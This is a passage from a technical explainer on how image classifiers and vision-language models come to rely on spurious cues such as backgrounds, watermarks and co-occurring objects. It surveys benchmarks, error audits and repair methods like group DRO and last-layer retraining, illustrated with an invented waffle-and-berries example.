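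This suggests deleting the hardest images in every class, a repair that requires no knowledge of the cue. It worked for the eyeglasses, but it should fail when the cue is strong. A strong cue makes even difficult images easy, so the hardest images left are mostly those that break the correlation, and the classifier needs them. For Waterbirds, Mulchandani and Kim therefore used background labels to delete hard images only from the groups with the usual pairing of bird and background. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* points out that such group labels are typically unknown.

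### Changing only the pairing

The pasted birds in Waterbirds look artificial, and the dataset's class imbalance complicates the results. *Spawrious*, a 2023 benchmark, avoids both problems by using an image generator to produce about 152,000 realistic pictures of four dog breeds in six kinds of scenery, with the same number of images for each breed. An automatic captioning program helped filter out pictures without a dog.

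In the simpler version, each breed appears on its own background in 97% of the images in one part of the training data and 87% in another. In the remaining images, all breeds share one background. At test time, each breed appears only on a background it never had in training, and in all but one case that background had belonged to another breed. A ResNet-18 with ordinary training reached 72%, 70% and 66% accuracy on three variants that differ only in which breeds go with which backgrounds. In the other version, one pair of breeds shares two backgrounds during training, the other pair shares two different ones, and the pairs swap backgrounds for the test. Accuracy on this version was 73%, 51% and 47%.

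The three variants of each version have identical cue frequencies, yet their results differ by up to 26 points, so how often a cue accompanies a class does not determine how much harm it does. The benchmark's creators picked the variants by how hard they were for an ordinary classifier, and do not explain why some are harder. A classifier that used only the background would have scored zero on five of the six variants and at most 25% on the sixth, where corgis appear on snow, a background absent from training. The networks had therefore also learned something about the dogs, or retained it from their earlier training on ImageNet, which includes many dog breeds.

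### When two cues predict the label equally well

If every waffle in the training set had berries and a visible grid, and no pancake had either, both features would predict the labels equally well. An experimenter can find out which one the classifier learned by testing it on waffles without berries and pancakes with berries.

In 2026, researchers ran 1,326 contests of this kind with text classifiers. In one of them, the first class contained computer code with Spanish text and the second contained English prose. After training a small language model to separate the classes, they tested it on Spanish prose and English code, and it sorted these by language. They repeated this with pairs drawn from 37 features and gave each feature a strength $s$, much like a chess rating, so that

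$$D_{AB} \approx s_A - s_B$$

where $D_{AB}$ measures how strongly the classifier follows feature A over feature B on the test passages. The strengths correctly predicted the winner in 92% of pairs left out of the calculation. Language was among the strongest features, and whether a passage contained a lie was among the weakest.

The design carries over directly to images, but the ratings do not, and it is unknown whether one number per feature would predict contests between visual features as well. The ranking also depended on the training method. When the researchers left the language model unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on its internal features, the strengths correlated weakly with those from training the whole model. A ranking of visual cues for one kind of image classifier may therefore not hold for another. Naming the intended feature in the instructions often helped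 the fully trained model, but this method can't be used with an ordinary image classifier because it takes no instructions.

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) describes a smaller experiment with "Dominoes" images, which have a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and an object that is harder to classify, such as a car or truck, in the bottom half. When the digit always matched the object's class in training, the network relied on the digit so completely that its worst-group accuracy was 0% on images where the two disagreed. This fits the simplicity bias described earlier.

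### Giving rare groups more weight

If a change that targets the cue improves accuracy on the exceptions, that is evidence that the cue was causing the errors. The most direct change is to make the exceptions count for more. Sagawa and colleagues sampled all four Waterbirds groups equally often, so the 56 waterbirds on land appeared in training as often as the 3,498 landbirds on land.

They also tried group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, which minimises the loss of whichever group is currently doing worst:

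$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \hat{P}_g}\big[\ell(\theta; (x,y))\big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $\hat{P}_g$ for the training images in group $g$, and $\ell$ for the loss on one image. The algorithm keeps a multiplier for each group, increases it when the group's loss is high, and uses it to scale the weight updates from that group's images.

In a comparison with tuned settings, worst-group accuracy was 63.7% with ordinary training, 88.0% with equal sampling and 91.4% with group DRO. All three used the same photographs and network design. This is good evidence that the unequal frequencies of the pairings caused much of the original failure, although equal sampling also corrects the shortage of waterbirds.

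Group DRO needs a limit on memorisation. With standard settings, the network fitted every training image, so the loss was close to zero in every group and reweighting the groups had little effect. Worst-group accuracy was only 76.9%. A much stronger penalty on large weights raised it to 84.6%. With ordinary training, the same penalty sharply lowered worst-group accuracy, to 21.3%, because the network could no longer memorise the exceptions and the training did little to make it learn a rule for them.

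### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on Waterbirds in the ordinary way, then replaced its decision layer. They kept the feature extractor fixed and trained the new layer on a small set of other images in which all four groups were equally large. A penalty favored setting the new layer's unhelpful weights to zero. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%.

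The toy waffle classifier shows how this can work. It labelled a berry pancake "waffle" because berries had a weight of 1 in the waffle logit. If retraining lowered that weight to 0.25 and changed nothing else, the pancake's logits would be 2 for "waffle" and 4 for "pancake", so the classifier would label it correctly. Both logits for the bowl of berries would be 1, so the classifier would no longer be confident that it was a waffle.

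| Method | Worst group | Average | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.7% | 97.0% | Sagawa and colleagues |
| Equal sampling of groups | 88.0% | 95.1% | Sagawa and colleagues |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 93.5% | Sagawa and colleagues |
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 98.1% | Kirichenko and colleagues |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.9% | 94.2% | Kirichenko and colleagues |
| Deleting hard images | 90.9% | 92.5% | Mulchandani and Kim |

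The two results for ordinary training differ by 11 points although both used a ResNet-50, so differences of a few points between the repairs probably mean little. All of the repairs lowered average accuracy, as expected, because the average is weighted by the skewed frequencies of the training set, under which the background is useful.

Retraining the last layer can only recombine features that the extractor already computes, so its success implies that the penultimate layer contained enough information to tell the birds apart, even while the original last layer relied on the background. Kirichenko and colleagues found further evidence for this by replacing the backgrounds with plain grey. A network trained without any exceptions scored 38.4% on the worst group with normal backgrounds, but 94% with grey ones. A network trained only on grey backgrounds scored 95.5%.

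The bird features could have come from the earlier training on ImageNet, so the Dominoes networks, which had no such training, are a better test. When the bottom half showed clothes, retraining the last layer recovered the core feature well, even from a network that had scored 0%. With cars and trucks, retraining recovered it well only if the training set contained some exceptions. A network can therefore learn a core feature that it barely uses, but a perfectly reliable and much simpler cue may prevent this.

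### Doubts about what the network had learned

A classifier could hold information about the bird without having a separate "bird" feature. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, studied photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign cases had a coloured patch on the skin, and none of the malignant ones did. Some internal features responded to the patch when there was one and to the lesion otherwise. Retraining the last layer kept some of these mixed features.

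In that study, retraining raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64% to 86%, but lowered it on benign lesions without a patch from 94% to 78%. Since neither group has the cue, part of the improvement may come from the model predicting "malignant", the rare class in training, more often in general.

Le and colleagues (2025) measured how much of each internal feature's heatmap fell on the cue. Retraining ResNet-18's last layer on the skin photographs raised worst-group accuracy from 37% to 71% and set 80% of the weights to zero, but the average overlap with the patch hardly changed, from 0.40 to 0.39. On Waterbirds, the overlap fell from 0.45 to 0.42. They conclude that retraining finds a better combination of features but doesn't really remove the cue. This conclusion depends on the heatmaps being accurate, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

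They also removed connections throughout the network to eliminate its response to the patch. This lowered accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 57% to 49%, so the connections must also have carried information about the disease. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) describes a method for extracting a smaller network that relies less on the cue from a biased one, without extensive retraining. When Le and colleagues applied it to the skin photographs, worst-group accuracy rose to 73% and the average overlap fell to 0.18. Core features and cues therefore seem to be partly separate and partly mixed inside a network.

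*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found that most of the method's benefit comes from the better balance of groups in the new images. This counts against another possible explanation, that the new layer learns to ignore the cue because it is trained on images the extractor had not seen. The extractor may still have learned the core feature before retraining, but someone has to supply balanced images for the new layer to rely on it.

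A failed repair is harder to interpret, because a core feature that cannot be recovered from the penultimate layer may still exist earlier in the network. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) found that networks sometimes discard important information before the last layer, and that using features from all layers improved worst-group accuracy.

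### Two cues at once

Most of these datasets contain one planted cue, but a photograph of a brunch table could contain several, such as berries, syrup and a certain kind of plate. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), Li, Evtimov and colleagues tested two cues at once. The task in their UrbanCars dataset is to classify a car as an "urban" type, such as a sedan, or a "country" type, such as a truck. They pasted each car onto an urban or rural background and put a second object beside it, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. Each cue matched the car in 95% of the training images, independently of the other, so neither matched in only 0.25%.

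After ordinary training, the classifier was 97.6% accurate when cues matched classes as often as in training. Accuracy was 15 points lower when only the background cue was misleading and 11 points lower when only the object cue was. When both were misleading, it fell by 69 points to about 28%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. A classifier that adds up evidence in a logit can produce this pattern. In an invented example, if the car contributes 3 points to the correct class and each cue adds or subtracts 2, one misleading cue leaves the total at 3, but two bring it to −1.

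Li and colleagues then applied repairs that used labels for one cue or both. The table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points, when the cues are wrong.

| Method | Background wrong | Object wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO, background labels only | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels only | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO, both labels | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
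| Last-layer retraining, both labels | 10.7 | 6.9 | 45.2 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

Suppressing one cue more than doubled the damage from the other. Li and colleagues compare this to the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. They leave the theory to later work, but gradient starvation is a plausible explanation. In this account, the model learns the object more slowly because of the background, until reweighting makes the background useless for predicting the class.

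Last-layer retraining did poorly when both cues were misleading, even with labels for both, so its success on Waterbirds does not extend to every dataset. Li and colleagues' method, Last Layer Ensemble, trains several decision layers on images altered in different ways, for example by swapping backgrounds. Another small classifier estimates which alteration a new image resembles and uses that estimate to weight the layers' predictions. This method worked much better, but engineers must know in advance which kinds of cue to alter.

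### The carton watermark

The same study also describes a cue that nobody planted. Many ImageNet training photographs of the class "carton" have a watermark in Chinese characters with the name of a carton factory or a contact person. None of the carton photographs in the validation set, which researchers use for testing, have one. A ResNet-50 recognised 48% of the validation cartons, compared with 76% of the images in all classes.

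To test the cue, Li and colleagues created ImageNet-W by putting a transparent watermark on every validation image. The watermark was the Chinese word for "shortcut", repeated three times. ResNet-50's accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points, but its overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. With the watermark added, it mislabelled a pencil sharpener as "carton", for example. Overall accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points across all tested models. CLIP models, which learn from huge collections of captioned web images, lost only about 4 to 5 points, but their accuracy on cartons also rose, by 12 to 16 points. Li and colleagues found watermarked cartons in one of those collections as well.

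A watermark across the middle of a picture also covers part of the object, so some of the 26.7-point overall loss may have nothing to do with cartons. The rise in ResNet-50's average probability for "carton", which was 7.6 percentage points over all images, is clearer evidence.

Li and colleagues also report the Whac-A-Mole effect on ImageNet, but the evidence is weaker than on UrbanCars. Retraining the last layer on images with altered textures increased the watermark's effect on carton accuracy from 30 points to 36. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so the six-point increase amounts to three photographs.

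### From planted to natural cues

ImageNet-W combines a natural cue in the training data with a planted one in the test data. Experiments that plant the cue in both prove that ordinary training can make a classifier rely on it, but they cannot show how common such cues are in ordinary datasets. Experimenters also tend to choose cues that are easy to define and add, such as a background or a line. Berries, by contrast, vary in colour, number and position, may hide part of the waffle, and often come with cream or a particular style of photography. A classifier that failed on pancakes with berries could be responding to any of these features.

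Most of these tests cannot show whether the cue alone would trigger the label, which is a limit of worst-group accuracy in general. For example, Waterbirds has no pictures of a lake without a bird, and UrbanCars has none of a street without a car.

Results for repairs may not transfer either. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* that the best methods on one benchmark can do poorly on another, and that some benchmarks do not measure performance meaningfully. They advise engineers to choose a method by its results on the benchmark most similar to their own problem. This is hard to do if they do not yet know which cue the classifier has learned.

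## Mistakes on ordinary photographs

Engineers who do not know which cue a classifier has learned can start from its mistakes. They run it on photographs it was not trained on, collect the ones it mislabels, note what else each picture shows, and look for something that repeatedly appears with the same wrong label.

### Side dishes

Photographs of meals often show several foods but have only one label. Kaur, Sikka and Divakaran (2017), in *Combining Weakly and Webly Supervised Learning for Classifying Food Images*, trained a network to recognise 101 dishes, partly on pictures from Google's image search. Some of the pictures labelled "guacamole" mostly show nachos. The researchers added a layer that produces a heatmap for each dish, marking the regions of the image that raise that dish's score.

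In some training pictures, the heatmap marked the right food, such as the rice in "fried rice". But chicken and rice appeared together so often that the network learned them as one category. In some pictures of gyoza, a type of dumpling, the heatmap marked the sauce instead of the dumplings. The network also mislabelled some test pictures of french fries because it responded to other foods that were only partly visible.

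The extra layer raised accuracy from 55.3% to 61.6% for a network trained only on the Google pictures, but only from 63.3% to 64.0% for one trained on hand-cleaned pictures. This is consistent with unlabelled side dishes causing part of the problem, although the Google pictures also included packaging and raw ingredients. Kaur and colleagues present selected examples and do not count such errors. The errors on french fries are milder than labelling a bowl of berries "waffle", because the network named a food that was in the picture.

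### Sorting the false waffles

The classifier from the worked calculation answers "waffle" whenever it detects a grid or berries. If tested on 1,000 new pancake photographs, 100 of them with berries, it labels 118 "waffle". These are all 100 berry pancakes and 18 plain ones with a grid from a ridged pan. An engineer who tags everything in the photographs will find berries in 85% of the mislabelled pancakes but in only 10% of all the pancakes.

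If syrup appeared in 70% of the mislabelled pancake photographs, there would be reason to suspect it only if it were less common in pancake photographs overall. Even a clear difference would not identify the cue. If the classifier relied on berries, whipped cream that usually comes with berries would also be over-represented among the mistakes. To separate the two, the engineer would have to edit the pictures and see which change affects the label.

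An engineer can also look for cues among the waffles that the classifier misses. Yang, Nushi and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning*, rank possible cues by the difference in accuracy

$$\delta(s) = \text{acc}(\text{images with } s) - \text{acc}(\text{images without } s)$$

calculated separately for each class. The toy classifier recognises every waffle with berries but only 70% of those without, so $\delta$ is 30 points for berries.

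Yang, Nushi and colleagues tested a CLIP model on ImageNet and tagged the images with a detector that can search for any object named in words. The model's accuracy on baby pacifiers was more than 60 percentage points lower when there was no baby in the picture, and it often mistook them for water bottles. Its accuracy on can openers was 45 points lower without a can. A person still has to judge each result, because some large differences come from features that belong to the object, such as the yellow of a taxi. The researchers removed the names of ImageNet classes from the detector's list, so they could not have found a cue that was itself a class.

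They used ImageNet's training images because 50 validation images per class were too few. This was reasonable for CLIP, which was not trained on ImageNet's labels. It would not work for a classifier trained on those labels, because it may make almost no mistakes on its own training images, as happened with the Waterbirds network.

### Two audits of ImageNet

For the May 2022 audit *When does dough become a bagel?*, five researchers reviewed all 676 apparent mistakes that a large vision transformer had made on 20,000 ImageNet validation images. An answer counted as an apparent mistake if it was not on the list earlier reviewers had made of all the acceptable labels they could find for the image. The five researchers examined each answer that was new to the dataset, discussed the images they disagreed on, and voted. They concluded that in 298 of the 676 cases the answer was right or debatable,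 or the official label was faulty.

The panel sorted the remaining 378 mistakes by type. In 64%, the network had confused similar classes, such as two breeds of dog. In another 14%, the object pictured was not on the list of classes and the network had chosen a similar one, and 8% involved unusual examples of a class. The panel attributed 13.8%, or 52 mistakes, to spurious correlations. In one of these, the network labeled a picture of a desk with a monitor and a mouse but no computer as "desktop computer". The share attributed to spurious correlations was 12.9% for a second, more accurate model.

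The panel assigned a mistake to this category if the predicted object was not plausibly in the picture, or if it resembled the labelled object in neither meaning nor appearance. This is a judgement about what the network may have used, which the panel did not test by changing the pictures. For supporting evidence, they found the ten training images whose internal features were most similar to those of a misclassified picture. For a picture wrongly labelled "dishwasher", eight of the ten showed cluttered dishes with the machine out of view. For a hammer standing upright outdoors, which the network had labelled "shovel", all ten showed shovels standing upright outdoors.

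Reviewing mistakes in this way is slow and requires trained people. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, published in early 2024, describes a program that does it automatically and reports results for 962 models. The program starts with the least serious explanations, checking whether the answer is acceptable after all, then whether it is a near miss, and then whether the picture shows an unusual example of its class. If none of these explanations fits, it checks for a spurious correlation, using a list of 1,019 pairs of classes that appear together in other ImageNet images. If the wrong answer and a correct label form one of these pairs, such as "ski" and "ski mask", the program attributes the mistake to a spurious correlation.

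For the best models, this category accounted for up to 15% of errors on man-made objects, making it the second-largest source of error the program identified. The share was much smaller for animals and other organisms. For man-made objects, the share grew as models became more accurate, so these errors declined more slowly than errors overall.

The two audits give similar percentages but often classify individual pictures differently. The program labelled 31 of the 378 mistakes in the manual audit as spurious correlations, and only 7 of these were among the 52 that the panel had labelled that way.

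| The program's verdict on the panel's 52 spurious cases | Mistakes |
|---|---|
| Confusion of similar classes | 10 |
| Similar object that is not on the list | 12 |
| Spurious correlation | 7 |
| Unexplained | 23 |

The disagreement arises partly because the program always assigns the mildest explanation that fits. It also misses any cue that has no class of its own, such as water, grass or a baby's face, because it can only pair one listed class with another. It would miss berries too if they were not on the list. Two listed classes could also appear together in a mistake by coincidence, so the 15% is a rough estimate that could be too low or too high.

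### Grouping errors by concept

Other programs group the mistakes without instructions on what to look for. An error slice is a group of images on which a model consistently fails. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) finds error slices with a concept bottleneck model, a network that first estimates whether each concept in a named list is present and then predicts the class from these estimates alone. For food, the concepts might include "grid", "berries" and "syrup".

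The method first looks for concepts that influence the mistakes. For each misclassified image, it sets one concept at a time to "absent" and then to "present", and measures how much the predicted class probabilities change:

$$T_i = (1-\hat c_i)\, D(\hat y_{i=0} \,\|\, \hat y) + \hat c_i\, D(\hat y_{i=1} \,\|\, \hat y)$$

Here $\hat c_i$ is the estimated probability that concept $i$ is present. The class probabilities are $\hat y$ before the change, and $\hat y_{i=0}$ and $\hat y_{i=1}$ after it. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The method keeps the concepts with the highest average scores for each class.

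It then clusters the misclassified images by their estimates for these concepts, favouring groups whose members have the same true concepts and the same estimated ones. Finally, the method changes the concepts again to find which ones most affect whether an image belongs to its group, and reports those as the explanation.

The formula may rank a cue too low when the model detects it with confidence. If the model is 99% sure that a picture contains berries, the effect of removing them counts for only 1% of its full size, so the berries could rank low even if they caused the mistake.

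Konforti and colleagues tested the method on datasets with known error groups. They matched each known group to the most similar discovered group and measured what share of the discovered group's images belonged to the known group, both among the ten most typical images and overall. The table compares the results with those of Domino, an earlier method that groups images by CLIP's internal features. Both methods analysed the same kind of concept bottleneck model.

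| Dataset | Known error groups | CB-SLICE, top ten | CB-SLICE, whole group | Domino, top ten | Domino, whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | landbirds on water, waterbirds on land | 83% | 76% | 62% | 24% |
| CelebA (portraits) | blond men, women with heavy make-up | 84% | 66% | 64% | 53% |
| MetaShift (pets) | cats outdoors, dogs indoors | 91% | 86% | 86% | 40% |

Matching requires knowing the answer in advance. An engineer who does not know it has to decide which of the discovered groups to investigate, and the method ranks them to help.

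On Waterbirds, it also found a group of mistakes that the planted cue does not explain, in which the model wrongly estimated that landbirds were medium-sized and labelled them "waterbird". About 94% of the birds annotated as medium-sized in the dataset are waterbirds, and nearly 100% of those in front of a lake are. The model labelled about 80% of landbirds on water correctly, so the background alone did not usually cause a mistake. This fits the UrbanCars result, where two misleading cues together lowered accuracy far more than either did alone.

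The method needs a list of concepts that covers the cause of the errors. If nobody had included "berries", the method would have to describe the berry pancakes using other concepts. Another limitation is that its explanations describe the concept bottleneck model, which may not have learned the same cues as the classifier the engineer uses.

### SpuriVerse

Vision-language models answer questions about images in words, so they are not limited to a fixed list of classes. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for these models built from the mistakes of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. The model was given 55,911 multiple-choice questions about pictures from existing benchmarks and answered 11,225 incorrectly.

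GPT-4o then reviewed its own mistakes, attributed 1,717 to spurious correlations and proposed a cue for each. Human annotators accepted only 194 of these. For each accepted case, the researchers used an image generator to make ten pictures with the cue and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. For example, a person holding an umbrella might lead a model to answer that it is raining even in bright sunshine, so the generated pictures showed sunny scenes with and without an umbrella. The researchers kept a case if the cue lowered accuracy by at least 30 percentage points for at least one of three models. This left 124 types of cue, about a third of which involved objects that commonly appear together.

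With ten pictures of each kind, 30 points is three pictures. If a cue had no effect and three models each answered half the questions correctly, independently of one another, at least one model would still pass the threshold about 34% of the time. Of the accepted cases, 64% passed, so many of the cues are probably real, but some may have passed by luck.

The researchers tested 15 models on the 124 original photographs. The best, the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored 35.0%, below the 40.7% expected from random guessing. On other questions from the same benchmarks, the models scored between 68% and 85%. The scores on the photographs are below chance partly because the researchers kept only questions that GPT-4o had answered incorrectly, and other models may make similar mistakes. The generated pictures with the cue avoid some of this selection effect. The best score on them was 50%, by OpenAI's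 o4-mini, which answered 84% of the other questions correctly.

Asking the models to reason step by step helped only sometimes. Warning them about misleading features raised GPT-4o's score on the original photographs from 16% to 42% and Qwen's from 38% to 52%.

Fine-tuning (training an existing model further) had a larger effect. The researchers fine-tuned two models on some types of cue and tested them on others.

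| Further training | Qwen, unseen cues | Qwen, other questions | Llama, unseen cues | Llama, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 81.2% | 41.6% | 73.4% |
| Original photographs | 45.6% | 81.4% | 59.2% | 66.5% |
| Generated pictures with cues | 78.4% | 67.2% | 80.0% | 56.8% |
| Generated pictures and other questions | 64.8% | 74.5% | 71.2% | 64.7% |

Yang, Lee and colleagues conclude that the models learned a general skill of ignoring shortcuts and attending to the whole scene. But the models may partly have learned to avoid whichever answer seemed most obvious, because every generated picture in the training set contained a cue for a wrong answer. That would help on the selected photographs and hurt on ordinary ones, where the obvious answer is usually right, and it could explain why the models lost 14 to 17 points on other questions.

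### Newer models

All 15 of these models date from 2025 or earlier. The closest evidence about 2026 models comes from tests of related weaknesses. For *MissingBench-Verified*, Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed an essential part, such as a bicycle's handlebar, from objects in 452 photographs and asked nine models in October 2026 whether the part was visible. The models reported the part missing in 40% to 70% of the edited photographs, compared with 98% for human annotators, and correctly answered at least 94% of the questions about the unedited photographs. They apparently inferred the missing part from the rest of the object, much as a classifier might infer a waffle from berries.

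*CueClash* (2026) reports a similar weakness in judging spatial relations, such as which of two objects is closer. GPT-5.5 answered 96% of the medium-difficulty questions correctly when the picture's flat layout pointed to the right answer, and 61% when the layout was misleading. The gap for Claude Opus 5.5 was about 21 points. Both models ran at low reasoning effort, so they might do better with more.

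Larger models are not necessarily less susceptible to spurious correlations. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) compared 194 CLIP-type models. Model size had a rank correlation of 0.68 with ImageNet accuracy, but only 0.05 with worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. Three models with ImageNet accuracies between 83% and 85% had worst-group accuracies of 31%, 74% and 86%. Training data mattered more than size. Among models trained on roughly two billion images, those trained on one carefully filtered collection averaged 79% on the worst group, compared with 54% for those trained on an unfiltered one.

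### When no photograph contradicts the cue

Sorting a classifier's errors can reveal a cue only if the cue causes errors in the test set. If every test waffle has berries and no other food does, a classifier that relies entirely on berries will get every waffle right, leaving no errors to sort. According to *Stranger Things* (2026), standard benchmarks fail to reveal such cues because their training and test images share the same patterns.

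A rare exception can easily be missing by chance. If 1% of pancakes have berries, a test set with 50 pancakes has a 61% chance of containing no berry pancake:

$$(1 - 0.01)^{50} \approx 0.61$$

It would take about 300 photographs of pancakes to have a 95% chance of including even one mislabelled pancake, and a single mistake would not establish a pattern. It was lucky that the manual audit included the upright hammer, because no other hammer in the validation set was upright or outdoors. Without that photograph, the audit would have contained no sign that the network might confuse such hammers with shovels.

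The carton watermark would also be hard to find by sorting errors, because no validation carton has it. An engineer would notice that the network missed many cartons, but nothing in those pictures would show why.

Mistakes on photographs of bowls of berries are even harder to detect, because none of the classifier's labels is correct for these images. *SPELUNKA* (2026) describes a similar limitation in earlier detection methods. They look for images on which a model does badly at a defined task, so they need a clear measure of performance.

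One solution is to search for the missing pictures elsewhere. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes using a language model to generate cues that might accompany an object, then a detector to search a large image collection for them. The collection is divided into four sets by whether the object and the cue are present. For waffles, the set with berries but no waffle would include berry pancakes and bowls of berries. Engineers could run the classifier on these pictures and count how often it labels them "waffle".

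This works only if the language model suggests the right cue and the collection contains suitable pictures. A factory's watermark, for example, is a much less obvious guess for cartons than berries are for waffles. Methods that examine the classifier's weights can find a suspected cue without such pictures.

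## Adding and removing the cue in test images

Berries often come with whipped cream, so sorting a classifier's mistakes by whether berries are present cannot show which of the two affects its labels. If an experimenter adds berries to a photograph of a plain pancake, changes nothing else, and the label changes, cream cannot be the cause. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, by Weng, Pegios and colleagues, gives a medical example. If chest X-rays with pacemakers usually also have text markers, comparing a classifier's accuracy with and without pacemakers cannot show which of the two it relies on. Removing only the pacemaker from an X-ray can show whether the classifier relies on it.

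Adding or removing the cue can also test the classifier on photographs it labels correctly, which an engineer who sorts only its mistakes would not see. Researchers call the edited copy a counterfactual image because it shows how the scene would look with one thing different.

### The four-cell test

A simple design uses waffles and pancakes, each with and without berries. Let $p$ be the average probability of "waffle" in each of the four cells. Berries then have two effects, one on each food, and the interaction is the difference between them:

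$$\text{adding} = p(\text{pancake, berries}) - p(\text{pancake, plain})$$

$$\text{removing} = p(\text{waffle, berries}) - p(\text{waffle, plain})$$

$$\text{interaction} = \text{removing} - \text{adding}$$

Suppose the classifier from the worked calculation, which used invented frequencies, is tested on images in which every waffle shows its grid and no pancake does.

| | Plain | With berries | Effect of berries |
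|---|---|---|---|
| Pancake | 12% | 65% | 53 points |
| Waffle | 94% | 99.5% | 5.5 points |

Berries add 2.60 to the difference between the waffle and pancake logits in both rows, so the interaction in logits is zero. The interaction in probabilities is about −47 points because the probability for waffles is already close to 100% and berries can barely raise it. An experimenter who only removed berries from waffles, and only looked at probabilities, might dismiss a cue that causes the classifier to mislabel every berry pancake. An interaction that remains in the logits is more informative. For example, if a classifier used berries only when it detected no grid, berries would add 2.60 to the logit difference on pancakes and nothing on waffles.

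Pasting berries onto a pancake also covers part of its surface and leaves cut edges. The experimenter can measure these side effects by pasting a topping that rarely comes with waffles, such as mushrooms, at the same place and size. Suppose, for illustration, that berries raised the probability of "waffle" by 53 points and mushrooms raised it by 8. About 45 points would then be specific to berries. Altering an equally large patch of tablecloth shows how much the output changes after any edit.

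Berries on a waffle can also hide its grid, a problem similar to the one with the ImageNet-W watermark. This would lower the probability of "waffle" and mask the effect of the cue. The experimenter can avoid this by placing the berries on the plate beside the food, or can cover the same spots with berry-shaped grey patches and compare the results.

None of the four cells contains berries without a waffle or pancake, so the test cannot show whether berries alone trigger the label. To test that, the experimenter has to erase the waffle or pancake and keep the berries.

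### Erasing the object or adding noise

In *Hard ImageNet* (2022), Moayeri, Singla and Feizi used three methods to erase the objects from images of 15 ImageNet classes, including "ski", "dog sled" and "hockey puck". Paid workers had outlined the objects. The researchers chose these classes because annotators had judged all five internal features they inspected for each class to be spurious. They tested a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer called DeiT, whose last layers they had retrained to choose among the 15 classes.

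| Test images | DeiT | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 96.8% | 94.3% |
| Object painted grey | 84.2% | 75.9% |
| Box around the object painted grey | 80.5% | 69.4% |
| Box filled with a neighbouring piece of the image | 81.2% | 67.4% |

Guessing would give 7%. When DeiT could choose from all 1,000 ImageNet classes, it still named the missing object in more than half of the images under every method. For these classes, the surroundings are often enough to produce the label. This suggests harmful features, although the figures include labels regardless of the classifier's confidence.

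The same researchers tried two repairs: adding noise to the backgrounds during training and retraining the last layer on images with balanced cues. With both repairs, ResNet-50 named the missing object in 63.9% of the images with filled boxes, down from 67.4%, and its accuracy on unchanged images fell to 91.3%. Both repairs changed only the last layer, so the small improvement does not show what retraining the whole network would achieve.

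Noise is a gentler intervention because it leaves the contents of the image partly visible. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, also from 2022, introduced RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes with an outline of every object. They added random noise either to the object or to the background, at seven strengths and ten times per strength, which came to about 350,000 trials for each type of model. Let $a_{fg}$ be the accuracy with noise on the object, $a_{bg}$ the accuracy with noise on the background, and $\bar a$ the average of the two. The relative foreground sensitivity is

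$$\text{RFS} = \frac{a_{bg} - a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar a,\, 1-\bar a)}$$

The denominator is the largest possible gap between the two accuracies given their average, so that models with different overall resistance to noise can be compared. A model with 90% accuracy under background noise and 70% under object noise scores 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. A negative score means that background noise lowers accuracy more than object noise does.

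On average, most models depended more on the object, but for ships and birds, noise in the background often did more damage than noise on the object. Heatmaps for these classes highlighted water, branches and bird feeders. ResNets trained to resist small malicious pixel changes had the lowest scores, which surprised the researchers because earlier work had linked reliance on backgrounds to vulnerability to such changes. On the Hard ImageNet classes, the two networks in the table above scored between −0.18 and −0.35.

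Adding the same noise to every pixel puts more total noise in a larger region, but the RIVAL10 results were similar when the total was equal. A more serious limit is that noise affects everything in the region, so it cannot isolate a cue. With a low score for ships, we cannot tell whether the classifier relies on the water or the coastline. With a low score for waffles, we would not be able to tell whether it relies on the berries or the plate.

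### Swapping backgrounds

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs. They sorted the images into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle. In one test set, each new background came from another photograph of the same class, and in a second set it came from a photograph of a random class. The table shows the accuracy of two ResNet-50 networks.

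| Training data | Original photographs | Same-class background | Random background |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of ImageNet | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% |
| The nine classes only | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% |

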